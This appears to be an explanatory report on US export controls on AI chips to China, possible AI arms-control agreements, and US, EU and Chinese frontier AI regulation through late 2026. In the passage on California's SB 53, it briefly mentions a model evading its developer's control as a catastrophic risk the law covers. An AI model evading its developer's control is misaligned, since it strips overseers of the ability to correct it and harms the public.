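# The United States, China and AI: Chip Export Controls and the Prospects for Arms Control

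## Chips, export licences and the kinds of arms control

Most of the companies that build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) are based in the United States and China. Since October 2022 the US government has restricted sales to China of the chips these models need, though it relaxed part of that restriction in January 2026. The two governments have been discussing the dangers of frontier AI since May 2026, and in September they agreed to set up a direct line for warnings about serious AI incidents.

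The chip rules are export controls, which require a company to get a government licence before it sends certain goods abroad. The talks are closer to arms control, in which rivals agree to limit or regulate a dangerous capability while remaining rivals. People disagree sharply about whether Washington should withhold chips, sell them or negotiate limits.

### Why computing power matters

"Compute" is the computing power used to train and run AI models, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP) or numbers of chips. Training sets a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, by passing enormous amounts of data through the model and adjusting the parameters a little each time. Inference is running the trained model to answer a question.

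*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) explains that both jobs consist mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers. That work splits into many small pieces that can run at the same time. An ordinary processor handles a few pieces at once, while a graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip first developed to draw images on a screen, handles thousands. This is why GPUs became the standard hardware for AI.

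The same paper cites estimates that the computing demand of large models doubles every six to ten months. By its own measurements, the speed of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs at 16-bit arithmetic doubles only about every 17 months. Developers therefore need more chips as well as better ones. In June 2025 the American company xAI was running about 230,000 GPUs in its Colossus data centre, according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), in which the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, warned against large sales. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which defends the controls, says their goal is to keep China from assembling the huge numbers of chips that AI at scale requires.

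Arithmetic speed usually limits training, and it also limits the first stage of inference, in which the model processes the user's question. In the second stage, the model produces its answer piece by piece, and the chip has to fetch parameters from memory again for each piece. The limit there is usually memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between memory and processor. A chip that is poor for training can therefore still be decent for inference. Nvidia's H20, designed for the Chinese market, is slow at arithmetic, but IFP rates it as highly competitive for its price on some inference work.

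### Who makes the chips

No country makes an advanced AI chip alone. Nvidia, a Californian company, designs the GPUs that most AI developers use, but other firms manufacture them. Nvidia's American rival AMD has caught up on some measures. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that AMD's best chip of 2025 was about 12 percent faster than Nvidia's at 16-bit arithmetic. They still did not expect many customers to switch, partly because so much AI software depends on CUDA, Nvidia's programming system. Google and Amazon also design AI chips, and Huawei, with its Ascend series, is the leading designer in China.

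Fabrication, the making of chips from silicon wafers, takes place mainly in Taiwan. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that leads the industry, makes both generations of Nvidia chips at the centre of the export debate, Hopper (which includes the H20 and H200) and the newer Blackwell (which includes the B200). SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer, makes Huawei's Ascend chips.

A finished AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. An H200 has six stacks. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung and America's Micron dominate the business, and Changxin Memory Technologies leads China's effort to catch up. HBM has become a bottleneck for everyone. In December, ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) listed it among the reasons AI chips are scarce and expensive.

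Chip factories rely on equipment made by other companies. Lithography machines use light to project a circuit pattern onto the wafer, and the finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet light. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of machines that use it. ASML and the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon also sell an older type that uses deep ultraviolet light. American firms are strong in other factory equipment, such as the tools that deposit and etch away thin layers of material, and in software for laying out chips. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), US exports of chipmaking equipment to China rose from $1.4 billion in 2014 to $6.8 billion in 2021, then fell to $4.2 billion in 2024.

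MUFG's *AI Chart Weekly* (2025), a bank's briefing for clients, treats the United States, Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan as one bloc with "enormous advantages" over China in chip software, design, equipment and high-end manufacturing. This is a fair description of where the skills are, but Washington governs only one member of the bloc. It had to negotiate with Japan and the Netherlands to align their equipment controls with its own, and much of American export law on chips is meant to cover goods made in other countries.

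### How an export licence works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the US government keep a list of controlled goods and forbid their export without permission. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules. Its Commerce Control List gives each type of item a code and a technical description. Advanced AI chips come under entry 3A090.

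A listed product can still be exported, but it may need a licence. The exporter first checks whether the product fits the description in an entry, and then whether that entry requires a licence for the destination country. Under BIS's 2023 revision of entry 3A090, for instance, a chip that needed a licence for China could go to Germany without one. The buyer's ownership also matters. BIS treats a sale to a company in Singapore with a Chinese parent much like a sale to China.

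When the rules require a licence, the exporter applies for one, and BIS decides together with other government agencies. The outcome depends heavily on the review policy, which sets the officials' default answer, if there is one. Under a "presumption of denial", they refuse unless the applicant gives them a compelling reason not to. Under "case-by-case" review, they have no default and weigh each application on its facts. In 2023 BIS also adopted a presumption of approval for many destinations that worried it less than China did.

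The difference between a presumption of denial and case-by-case review is large in practice, because few companies apply for a licence they expect to be denied. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved the H200 and comparable chips from the first policy to the second for exports from the United States to China. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year as a result. Approval can carry conditions. Under this rule, an independent American laboratory has to test samples from every shipment before it leaves.

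The Entity List names foreign companies and people whose activities BIS considers contrary to US national security or foreign policy. Exporters need a licence to send them controlled goods and, often, ordinary ones. Huawei and SMIC are both on the list. Its weakness is that it has to be kept up to date. The Congressional Research Service pointed out in September 2025 that Changxin was not listed and could still buy American chipmaking equipment, and that some Chinese firms had restructured to get around the listings.

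Under the foreign direct product rule, an item made abroad can fall under US export law if the factory used certain US technology, software or equipment to make it, even if the item never enters the United States. BIS applied the rule to Huawei in 2020. A foundry in Taiwan that used American tools then needed a US licence to make chips for Huawei, and hardly any advanced foundry could do without them. In 2024 BIS expanded the rule to cover chipmaking equipment and more types of chip, and its new HBM controls reached South Korean companies operating in China.

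All of this concerns goods shipped across borders, but a Chinese company can also rent time on chips that stay in a data centre in a third country, which is known as remote access. Del Sozzo and colleagues noted in January 2026 that the export controls did not stop unsanctioned customers in China from doing this.

### Total processing performance

To decide which chips need a licence, BIS had to define what makes a chip powerful. Its main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) defines as

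TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate computations the chip can do each second, in trillions. A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and it is the basic step in multiplying grids of numbers. The formula doubles MacTOPS because manufacturers count each multiply-accumulate as two operations. So in practice, TPP is the speed on the manufacturer's data sheet, in trillions of operations per second, times the bit length.

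The bit length is the number of binary digits used to store each input. Chips work faster on shorter, less precise numbers. For example, a chip that does 300 trillion operations a second at 16 bits can typically do 600 trillion at 8. Multiplying by the bit length gives 4,800 either way, so a manufacturer cannot change the score just by quoting a different format. If the formats give different scores, the highest counts.

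Manufacturers' data sheets often give speeds "with sparsity", which assume that half the numbers are zeros in a regular pattern that the chip can skip. The legal definition uses the "dense" speed, which doesn't assume this and is half the advertised speed for the figures used here.

Nvidia lists the H200 at 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second with sparsity, or 989.5 trillion without it. Multiplying 989.5 by 16 gives 15,832, the same figure the South China Morning Post gives, citing Bernstein Research. Nvidia lists an eight-chip B200 board at 36,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second with sparsity, or 18,000 trillion without it, which is 2,250 trillion per chip. Multiplying 2,250 by 16 gives 36,000 for each chip. The H20 does 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second without sparsity, according to IFP, and multiplying 296 by 8 gives 2,368.

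| Chip | Dense operations per second at 16 bits (trillions) | At 8 bits (trillions) | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 148 | 296 | 2,368 |
| H200 | 989.5 | 1,979 | 15,832 |
| B200 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 36,000 |

The 2023 definition controls chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more. Slower data-centre chips also need a licence if they have enough "performance density", which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. This applies to chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Without the density test, a buyer could get the same computing power by combining many small chips that each stayed under the limit.

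Nvidia cut down its Hopper processor to meet these limits, as Tom's Hardware reported, giving the H20 a score of 2,368, just below 2,400. The processor's large area helped keep the density low. The 2026 rule added a higher set of limits, allowing case-by-case review only for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200, with a bandwidth of 4,800, meets both conditions, and the B200 meets neither.

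TPP compares chips of the same generation reasonably well but is less reliable across generations. IFP objects that it treats 4-bit arithmetic as fully comparable with 8-bit arithmetic, although 4-bit numbers are often too imprecise for training. For example, Nvidia's B300, an upgraded Blackwell chip, is no faster than the B200 at 8 or 16 bits, but its 4-bit speed of 13,500 trillion operations a second raises its TPP to 54,000.

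Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the B300, then the best Nvidia chip available to Americans, had 23.6 times the TPP of the H20 and 3.54 times that of the H200. At 8 bits, the B300's advantage over the H200 is only about 2.3 times. But the H200 is falling further behind. Nvidia is now bringing its next generation, Rubin, into full production, and the preliminary specifications imply a TPP of 140,000, nearly nine times the H200's.

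### From hotlines to inspections

Rivals have signed many arms control agreements that are more modest than treaties capping the number of warheads. An arms-control-style agreement on AI could take any of the following forms, listed roughly from weakest to strongest.

- A hotline commits the parties only to being reachable. Washington and Moscow set one up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. The incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026 is of this type.
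- Notification obliges each side to tell the other before it does something alarming. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give at least 24 hours' notice of long-range ballistic missile launches. For AI, the equivalent might be advance notice of an unusually large training run.
- Rules of conduct govern how the parties behave while they go on competing. The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement told American and Soviet captains to keep their distance and not to simulate attacks on each other's ships. It did not limit the size of either navy.
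- A ban on a use leaves the technology alone and forbids one application of it. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited chemical and biological weapons in war, but countries could still make and stockpile them. A promise to keep AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons would follow the same pattern.
- A numerical limit with inspection caps the capability itself and lets each side check the other. New START, the treaty that the United States and Russia signed in 2010, allowed each country 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and up to 18 on-site inspections a year. An AI version might cap the compute in a single training run and send inspectors into data centres.

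The order is only approximate, because how much an agreement demands is separate from how well it allows for verification, the methods by which each party checks that the others comply. The Geneva Protocol required more of its members than a launch notice does, but it had no inspectors, whereas satellites can detect an unannounced missile launch.

AI also differs from everything on that list in being a general-purpose civilian technology. A nuclear warhead has one function and belongs to a government, whereas private companies build most frontier models and own most of the chips, and the same chip can serve a hospital, a search engine or an army. The funding is also largely commercial. ABC News, citing the International Energy Agency, put capital spending by five large technology companies at more than $400 billion in 2025. Export law calls goods with both civilian and military uses "dual-use",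 and BIS handles the overlap by checking who the customer is. To get case-by-case review for an H200 sale to China, the exporter must confirm that the chips are not for a military user.

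## What US export rules forbid, and how they reached this point

The US chip rules have changed almost every year since 2022. Until early 2025, most changes closed a gap that companies had found in the previous version. Since then, the Trump administration has loosened some controls and tightened others, sometimes reversing itself on the same chip within months. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the latest rule, still describes a clear long-term trend towards more control, though it has come "in fits and starts".

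### The gaps BIS closed between 2022 and 2024

The October 2022 rule required a licence for a chip only if its arithmetic speed multiplied by bit length reached 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. This link speed mattered because a large training run uses thousands of chips that constantly pass results to one another. Nvidia's A100, then the standard AI chip, met both conditions, with a score of 4,992 and a link speed of 600. Nvidia reduced the link speed to 400, kept the arithmetic speed the same and sold the modified chip in China as the A800. It changed the faster H100 in the same way to make the H800.

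In October 2023 BIS replaced the link-speed condition with limits on total processing performance (TPP) and performance density, so both redesigned chips now needed a licence. BIS said the package closed loopholes, and Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023) cited press reports that updates would follow at least once a year. Nvidia responded with the H20.

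The 2023 package also introduced the ownership test. The first rule had depended mainly on a chip's destination, so a Chinese company could buy through a subsidiary in another country. According to a legal briefing on Mondaq, that loophole closed in November 2023.

China could still make its own AI chips, and the next round of controls restricted the inputs. The October 2022 rule had already required licences for American equipment going to Chinese factories that made processors at roughly the 14-nanometre generation or better. In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended the controls to 24 more types of chipmaking equipment and, for the first time, to high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The memory control covers stacks that move more than 2 gigabytes per second per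 square millimetre of their area, which includes every generation used in AI chips. BIS also added 140 names to the Entity List that week.

The memory control applied only to HBM sold separately. A stack already attached to a processor counted as part of the processor, so Nvidia could keep selling China the H20, which includes HBM.

### The Diffusion Rule and the H20 reversals

By the end of 2024, the largest remaining gap in the controls was that chips could go to a data centre in a third country, such as Malaysia, without much scrutiny, and a Chinese company could then rent them. The Biden administration responded in its last week with the AI Diffusion Rule. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* describes the rule's subject as the worldwide spread of large chip clusters and of the most advanced models.

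The rule divided countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies could buy chips nearly freely, while arms-embargoed countries such as China remained shut out. Most other countries each got an allowance of 790 million TPP (about 50,000 H100s) through the end of 2027, which trusted companies had ways to exceed. The rule would also have required licences to export the weights (the trained parameters) of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

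Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Days before that date, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would write a replacement. Chip companies and governments in the middle tier had protested against the rule. But its text remained in the regulations for another 18 months, and according to Morrison Foerster, exporters could not be sure which parts still applied.

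A less famous rule from the same week of January 2025 remains in force. Researchers had recently found a processor made by TSMC inside a Huawei AI product. TSMC could not legally make one for Huawei, but another designer had placed the order. In response, the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires a foundry to presume that any processor made with an advanced process is a restricted AI chip, and to get a licence unless it can overcome that presumption. An April 2026 amendment (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) lists three ways to overcome it, which depend on BIS having approved the chip's designer, BIS having approved the company that packages the chip, or the designer meeting set criteria for "authorized" status.

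Policy on Nvidia's H20 chip changed even faster. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia by letter that it now needed a licence to sell the chip to China, even though the H20 was under every published threshold. BIS can impose such a requirement on a single company without changing the regulations. Nvidia wrote off billions of dollars in inventory and commitments. In July the administration said it would grant the licences, and in August it emerged that Nvidia and AMD had agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from chips sold to China under those licences.

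On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a far stronger chip. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the terms allow sales of the H200 and AMD's MI325X in exchange for a 25 percent fee to the US government.

The H200 was a large step up from the H20 but a smaller one from the H800, which Chinese companies could buy without a licence until autumn 2023. The H800 had the same 16-bit arithmetic speed as the H200. The H200 has a link between chips that is more than twice as fast, which matters for large training runs, and considerably more memory, which matters for inference.

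### The terms for selling an H200

BIS turned the announcement into a rule that took effect on 15 January 2026. The rule limits case-by-case review to chips with a TPP under 21,000 and a memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X falls just within these limits, at about 20,900 and 6,000. Chips that exceed them still face a presumption of denial.

Meeting the speed limits is only the start. An application that lacks the required certifications also goes back to a presumption of denial. The Bureau of Industry and Security requires the exporter to show the following:

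- **Volume.** China and Macau together may receive no more than half as much of a given chip as American customers have received for use in the United States. The count runs from the chip's launch to the date of the application, and it is in total TPP, which for a single model comes to the same thing as counting chips.
- **American supply.** Exports to China must not delay any existing or new American order for the company's advanced chips. Nor may they use foundry capacity, anywhere in the world, that would otherwise make equally good or better chips for American users.
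- **Testing.** The laboratory that tests each shipment must have its headquarters in the United States, do the work there and have no financial stake in the sale. It checks TPP, memory size and bandwidth, and the speed of the links to other chips.
- **Customers.** The buyer and anyone who uses the chips remotely must have no military, military-intelligence or weapons purpose, and must not be on the Entity List. The buyer must describe how it screens its own customers and how it physically guards the chips.
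- **Cloud use.** If the buyer plans to rent the chips out, the exporter must give BIS a list of the intended Chinese customers, along with any from seven other places, including Russia, Iran and North Korea. Models trained on the chips may not pass to users the application left out unless BIS agrees.

The volume cap limits China to half the number of a given chip that American customers have bought. If they had bought a million H200s, China could have up to 500,000. A chip designed only for the Chinese market would have no American sales, so its cap would be zero. On its face, this prevents Nvidia from selling another chip made for China, as it did with the A800 and the H20. The H200 cap should also grow slowly from here, because American buyers are moving on to Blackwell and Rubin.

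The supply condition is harder to interpret. TSMC's advanced production lines are in heavy demand, so almost any wafer used to make H200s for China could in principle have been used for an American customer's chips. Read literally, the condition could block most sales, but in practice it gives BIS wide discretion because officials decide what evidence is good enough.

The new policy applies only to chips shipped from the United States to users in China or Macau. The presumption of denial still applies if a distributor in Singapore wants to send H200s on to Shanghai, or if a Chinese company wants them for its own data centre outside China.

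### How the government collects its 25 percent

The payment comes from an import tariff that Trump imposed at the same time as the H200 rule, which does not mention the payment. He imposed the tariff under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president tax imports on national security grounds. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the tariff and the export policy use the same performance thresholds.

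The United States uses an import tariff to charge for exports of Nvidia's H200 chips to China. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia would normally have no reason to send China-bound chips through the United States. But the export rule covers only shipments that leave from the United States after testing there. Each chip therefore has to enter the country, where the importer pays 25 percent of its declared value, before it can go to China. Chips for American data centres and several other domestic uses are exempt, so the tariff falls mainly on chips that are re-exported.

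The arrangement is easier to defend legally than the 15 percent deal for the H20 because it is formally a duty on imports. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act forbids the government to charge a fee for considering a licence application. A court might still treat the duty as an export tax or a licence fee, since Trump announced the payment as the price of permission. But the companies with the clearest standing to sue want the licences, which gives them a reason not to.

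### The remote-access rule of November 2026

These rules did not cover renting computing power. In 2009 BIS had issued an opinion that supplying computing power over the internet was not an export, and it confirmed that view in 2014. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that a foreign data centre could therefore legally let a Chinese company use chips that nobody could legally ship to it.

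The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed much of that gap on 19 November 2026 with a rule it did not write. Its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general). A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, that having other agencies write a BIS rule was unprecedented in the fellow's experience.

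The rule leaves the 2009 opinion partly in place, because it regulates the chips and not the rental. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), requires a company to get a licence before sending advanced chips to a data centre that it knows will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. US export law counts awareness of a high probability as knowledge, so a supplier cannot avoid the requirement by not asking. BIS reviews these licence applications case by case.

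The obligation continues after delivery. If a data centre in Johor buys its chips for European customers and later takes on a large Chinese one, the operator needs a licence for the change of use, even if it had no part in the original export. Building the chips into a foreign-made server does not remove the obligation. Many export rules exempt products whose American content is below a certain share of their value, but Morrison Foerster notes that this one has no such threshold.

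#### What 12,000,000 TPP means

"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. The H200 has a TPP of 15,832, so the number of H200s at the threshold is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

or about 95 servers of eight chips each. Because the threshold is in TPP, newer chips reach it sooner. The same division gives 333 B200s, 222 B300s or, on preliminary specifications, about 86 of Nvidia's coming Rubin chips.

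A cluster of that size is far too small to train a frontier model. At 16 bits, 12,000,000 TPP is 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second. Large training runs achieve perhaps 40 percent of their chips' peak speed, which leaves 3 × 10^17. At that rate, a run of 10^26 operations, the size at which the Diffusion Rule would have begun to control a model's weights, would take more than ten years. Training at 8 bits would cut this to about five. But 758 H200s are enough to adapt an existing model, run experiments or serve a finished model to many users, and Chinese companies can still rent that much without anyone applying for a licence.

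To stop companies from avoiding the limit by renting 700 chips in each of several buildings, the rule adds up the computing power of "linked data centers", which are sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system. Sites without such links count separately, so a Chinese company could presumably still spread its rentals across unconnected providers. Those chips would be of little use for training one large model because they could not exchange data quickly. The separation hardly matters for inference, since each site can answer users' questions independently.

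#### Deadlines and exemptions

Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one will "face future export restrictions". The threat of restrictions, where one would expect a penalty for breaking the law, may reflect doubt about how far BIS can apply the rule to chips that companies installed legally before it existed. Morrison Foerster describe some of BIS's claims about the legal status of those earlier deployments as contestable. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, and BIS can revise the rule afterwards.

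Commercial recommender systems, which pick products for an online shop or videos for a social media feed, are exempt. BIS does not consider them a comparable threat to national security. Several of China's largest technology companies run such systems and use the same kinds of chip for language models, so the exemption's effect will depend largely on how well data centre operators can tell what their tenants are doing.

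#### Five more countries, foundries and the formal repeal

The second part of the rule now requires a licence for advanced chips bound for Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, whoever the customer is. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sees a higher than normal risk that chips sent to these countries will end up with forbidden buyers. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. BIS also threatens governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower standing in the export control system.

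Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from the five-country requirement as long as the exporter files reports, which Stan says are monthly. An American cloud company can therefore keep filling a data centre in Malaysia with chips without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to wait for one. The exemption does not extend to the remote-access control, so the American company still needs permission to serve large Chinese customers from there.

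The rule also removes some of the ways foundries could overcome the presumption that an advanced processor is a restricted AI chip. This change affects chips from designers that BIS has not approved or authorised and that are located, or have a parent company, in a country to which AI chip exports need a licence. That group has just grown by five countries, so a chip start-up in Singapore may now find it harder to get a design made in Taiwan.

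Finally, the rule formally repeals the Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights, which never took effect. BIS kept two parts: a licence exception for companies that send chips abroad as part of manufacturing, and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips.

The November rule does part of what the Diffusion Rule would have done, but more narrowly. The Diffusion Rule would have rationed chips to most of the world, while the November rule puts few limits on how much computing power the world may buy and focuses on who ends up using it.

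### What China can buy, rent and make

| What a Chinese company wants to do | Position on 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Buy H200s or MI325Xs for use in China | Licence needed; case-by-case review, on the January conditions |
| Buy H20s for use in China | Licence needed since April 2025; the government agreed that July to grant them |
| Buy B200s, B300s or anything faster | Licence needed; presumption of denial |
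| Buy advanced chips for its own data centre abroad | Licence needed; presumption of denial |
| Rent up to 12,000,000 TPP in a foreign data centre | No licence needed under the remote-access rule |
| Rent more than that | Licence needed for the data centre's chips; case-by-case review; recommender systems exempt |
| Buy HBM stacks separately | Licence needed |
| Have a foreign foundry make an advanced AI chip | Licence needed |
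| Buy American tools for an advanced chip factory | Licence needed |

Oddly, a Chinese company that wants 2,000 H200s in Malaysia faces a presumption of denial if it tries to buy them, but only case-by-case review if it rents them. BIS may prefer that a third party hold the chips and be able to switch them off. There is no record of decisions under the new rule yet, so it is too early to know whether the difference will matter.

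The remote-access rule also covers only chips that leave the United States or move within another country, so it doesn't cover chips that stay in a data centre in Virginia. If a Chinese company rents those chips, the old opinion that remote use is not an export still appears to apply.

US law has less control over what China makes with its own resources. Chinese companies may design any chip, and they can still buy much of the American equipment used to make older chips. They need no licence to use Chinese tools or Chinese memory. The controls work by denying Chinese factories the foreign machines and components that would let them make better chips in larger numbers. US permission to buy a chip also doesn't guarantee a sale, and Beijing has discouraged its companies from buying the H200.

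### The chip bills in Congress

The rules above are all regulations, which a president can change without a vote in Congress. Exports of the H20 went from legal to forbidden to legal again within four months in 2025. Several bills would limit that power, but none had become law by 6 December 2026.

In October 2025 the Senate included the GAIN AI Act in its version of the annual defence bill. The act would have made chipmakers offer scarce chips to American customers before selling them to China. Negotiators dropped it that December, but the H200 rule's supply condition is a weaker version of the same idea. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS explicit power over chip rentals.

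The main export-control bill now is one that its sponsor, the Republican senator Jim Banks, calls SI Overwatch. It appears to be a counterpart to the AI OVERWATCH Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved by 42 votes to 2 in January. The House bill would let Congress review and block chip sales to China much as it can block arms sales. According to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026), Banks's version also includes measures by the Republican senators Dave McCormick, Tom Cotton and Pete Ricketts. Some of these may resemble their earlier bills. Cotton's Chip Security Act of 2025 would require controlled chips to include a way to check their location. The SAFE Chips Act, which Ricketts introduced with the Democrat Chris Coons, would have barred licences for anything better than the H20 for 30 months. A similar bar now would end H200 sales.

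In September 2026, public pressure came largely from Democrats, who used Trump's meeting with Chinese president Xi Jinping to attack the administration's approach, as Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reported. By November, many Republicans had joined them, according to Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* (2026). The immediate cause was a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of passing Nvidia chips on.

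On 3 December Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang testified at the Senate Banking Committee's *Protecting America’s AI Advantage* hearing. PBS News' *Huang knew chips went to China and 'wants to sell more'* (2026) reports that Banks accused him there of dismissing national security warnings. The same day, the committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, backed the slate of chip bills for the first time. Politico called this a significant endorsement of measures that committee members want in the year-end defence bill, as quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

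Scott's support removes one obstacle, since the Senate Banking Committee oversees export controls. The two chambers must still include the bills in the final text they agree on, and the president must then sign it. The GAIN AI Act failed at the first of these steps.

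## How the United States, the European Union and China regulate AI

The US Congress has not passed a general law on AI. American rules for frontier models come from a few states and, increasingly, from informal arrangements with the White House. The European Union has one broad statute, the AI Act. China has a series of narrower measures, most of which cover services available to the public.

### State laws in the United States

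California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and mitigate catastrophic risks and how they protect their model weights from theft.

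The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only certain causes, such as expert-level help with biological weapons, cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and a model evading its developer's control.

When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how much outside testers were involved. It must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. It must also send that office regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million in penalties per violation.

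SB 53 leaves each company to choose its own safety tests and thresholds, and the state can then penalise the company for not following them.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that brought it close to SB 53, but the act gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Neither law lets a state official stop a release.

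President Trump wants one federal standard to replace state AI laws. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) describes a December 2025 executive order that aims for a "minimally burdensome" national framework. A president can't cancel state laws by executive order, so the administration has looked for other ways to discourage them. According to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026*, the order directs agencies to challenge state rules, and the White House has also pressured Republican allies in states such as Florida and Utah. Pillsbury notes that the Justice Department has joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination.

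Congress could override the state laws but has been reluctant. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan proposed a compromise, the draft Great American AI Act, which paired federal safety rules with limits on state ones. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* says that for three years the draft would have overridden state laws specifically about AI model development. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) lists three state laws on frontier developers that the draft could have displaced.

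### How Washington came to influence releases

The Institute for Law & AI reports that Trahan backed the draft because of the hacking abilities of Mythos, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. The administration shared this concern. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, directed officials to develop classified tests of models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency uses these tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".

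The order also called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners got them. That part of the order explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing of new models.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. US export law can treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the country as an export. Anthropic shut off both models for everyone. On 30 June it announced that the department had lifted the controls (quoted in Willison, 2026).

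OpenAI agreed to a government request to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at first. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the scheme is voluntary in name only and that OpenAI complied because it had seen what happened to Anthropic. The think tank accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, but objects that officials finished the framework in August without publishing it, so a president could favour friendly companies without outsiders knowing.

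The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* reports the White House's denial that it approves releases, along with a CNBC report that the government must now explicitly approve the companies' lists of early-access partners. Axios's source also said that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before the Anthropic order, which makes it less likely that fear alone explains OpenAI's decision. But the government has shown that it can take a model off the market within hours, and any company has to consider that when deciding whether to refuse a request.

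The administration has since added public commitments. In September, six companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that a White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told AI companies in October to report incidents.

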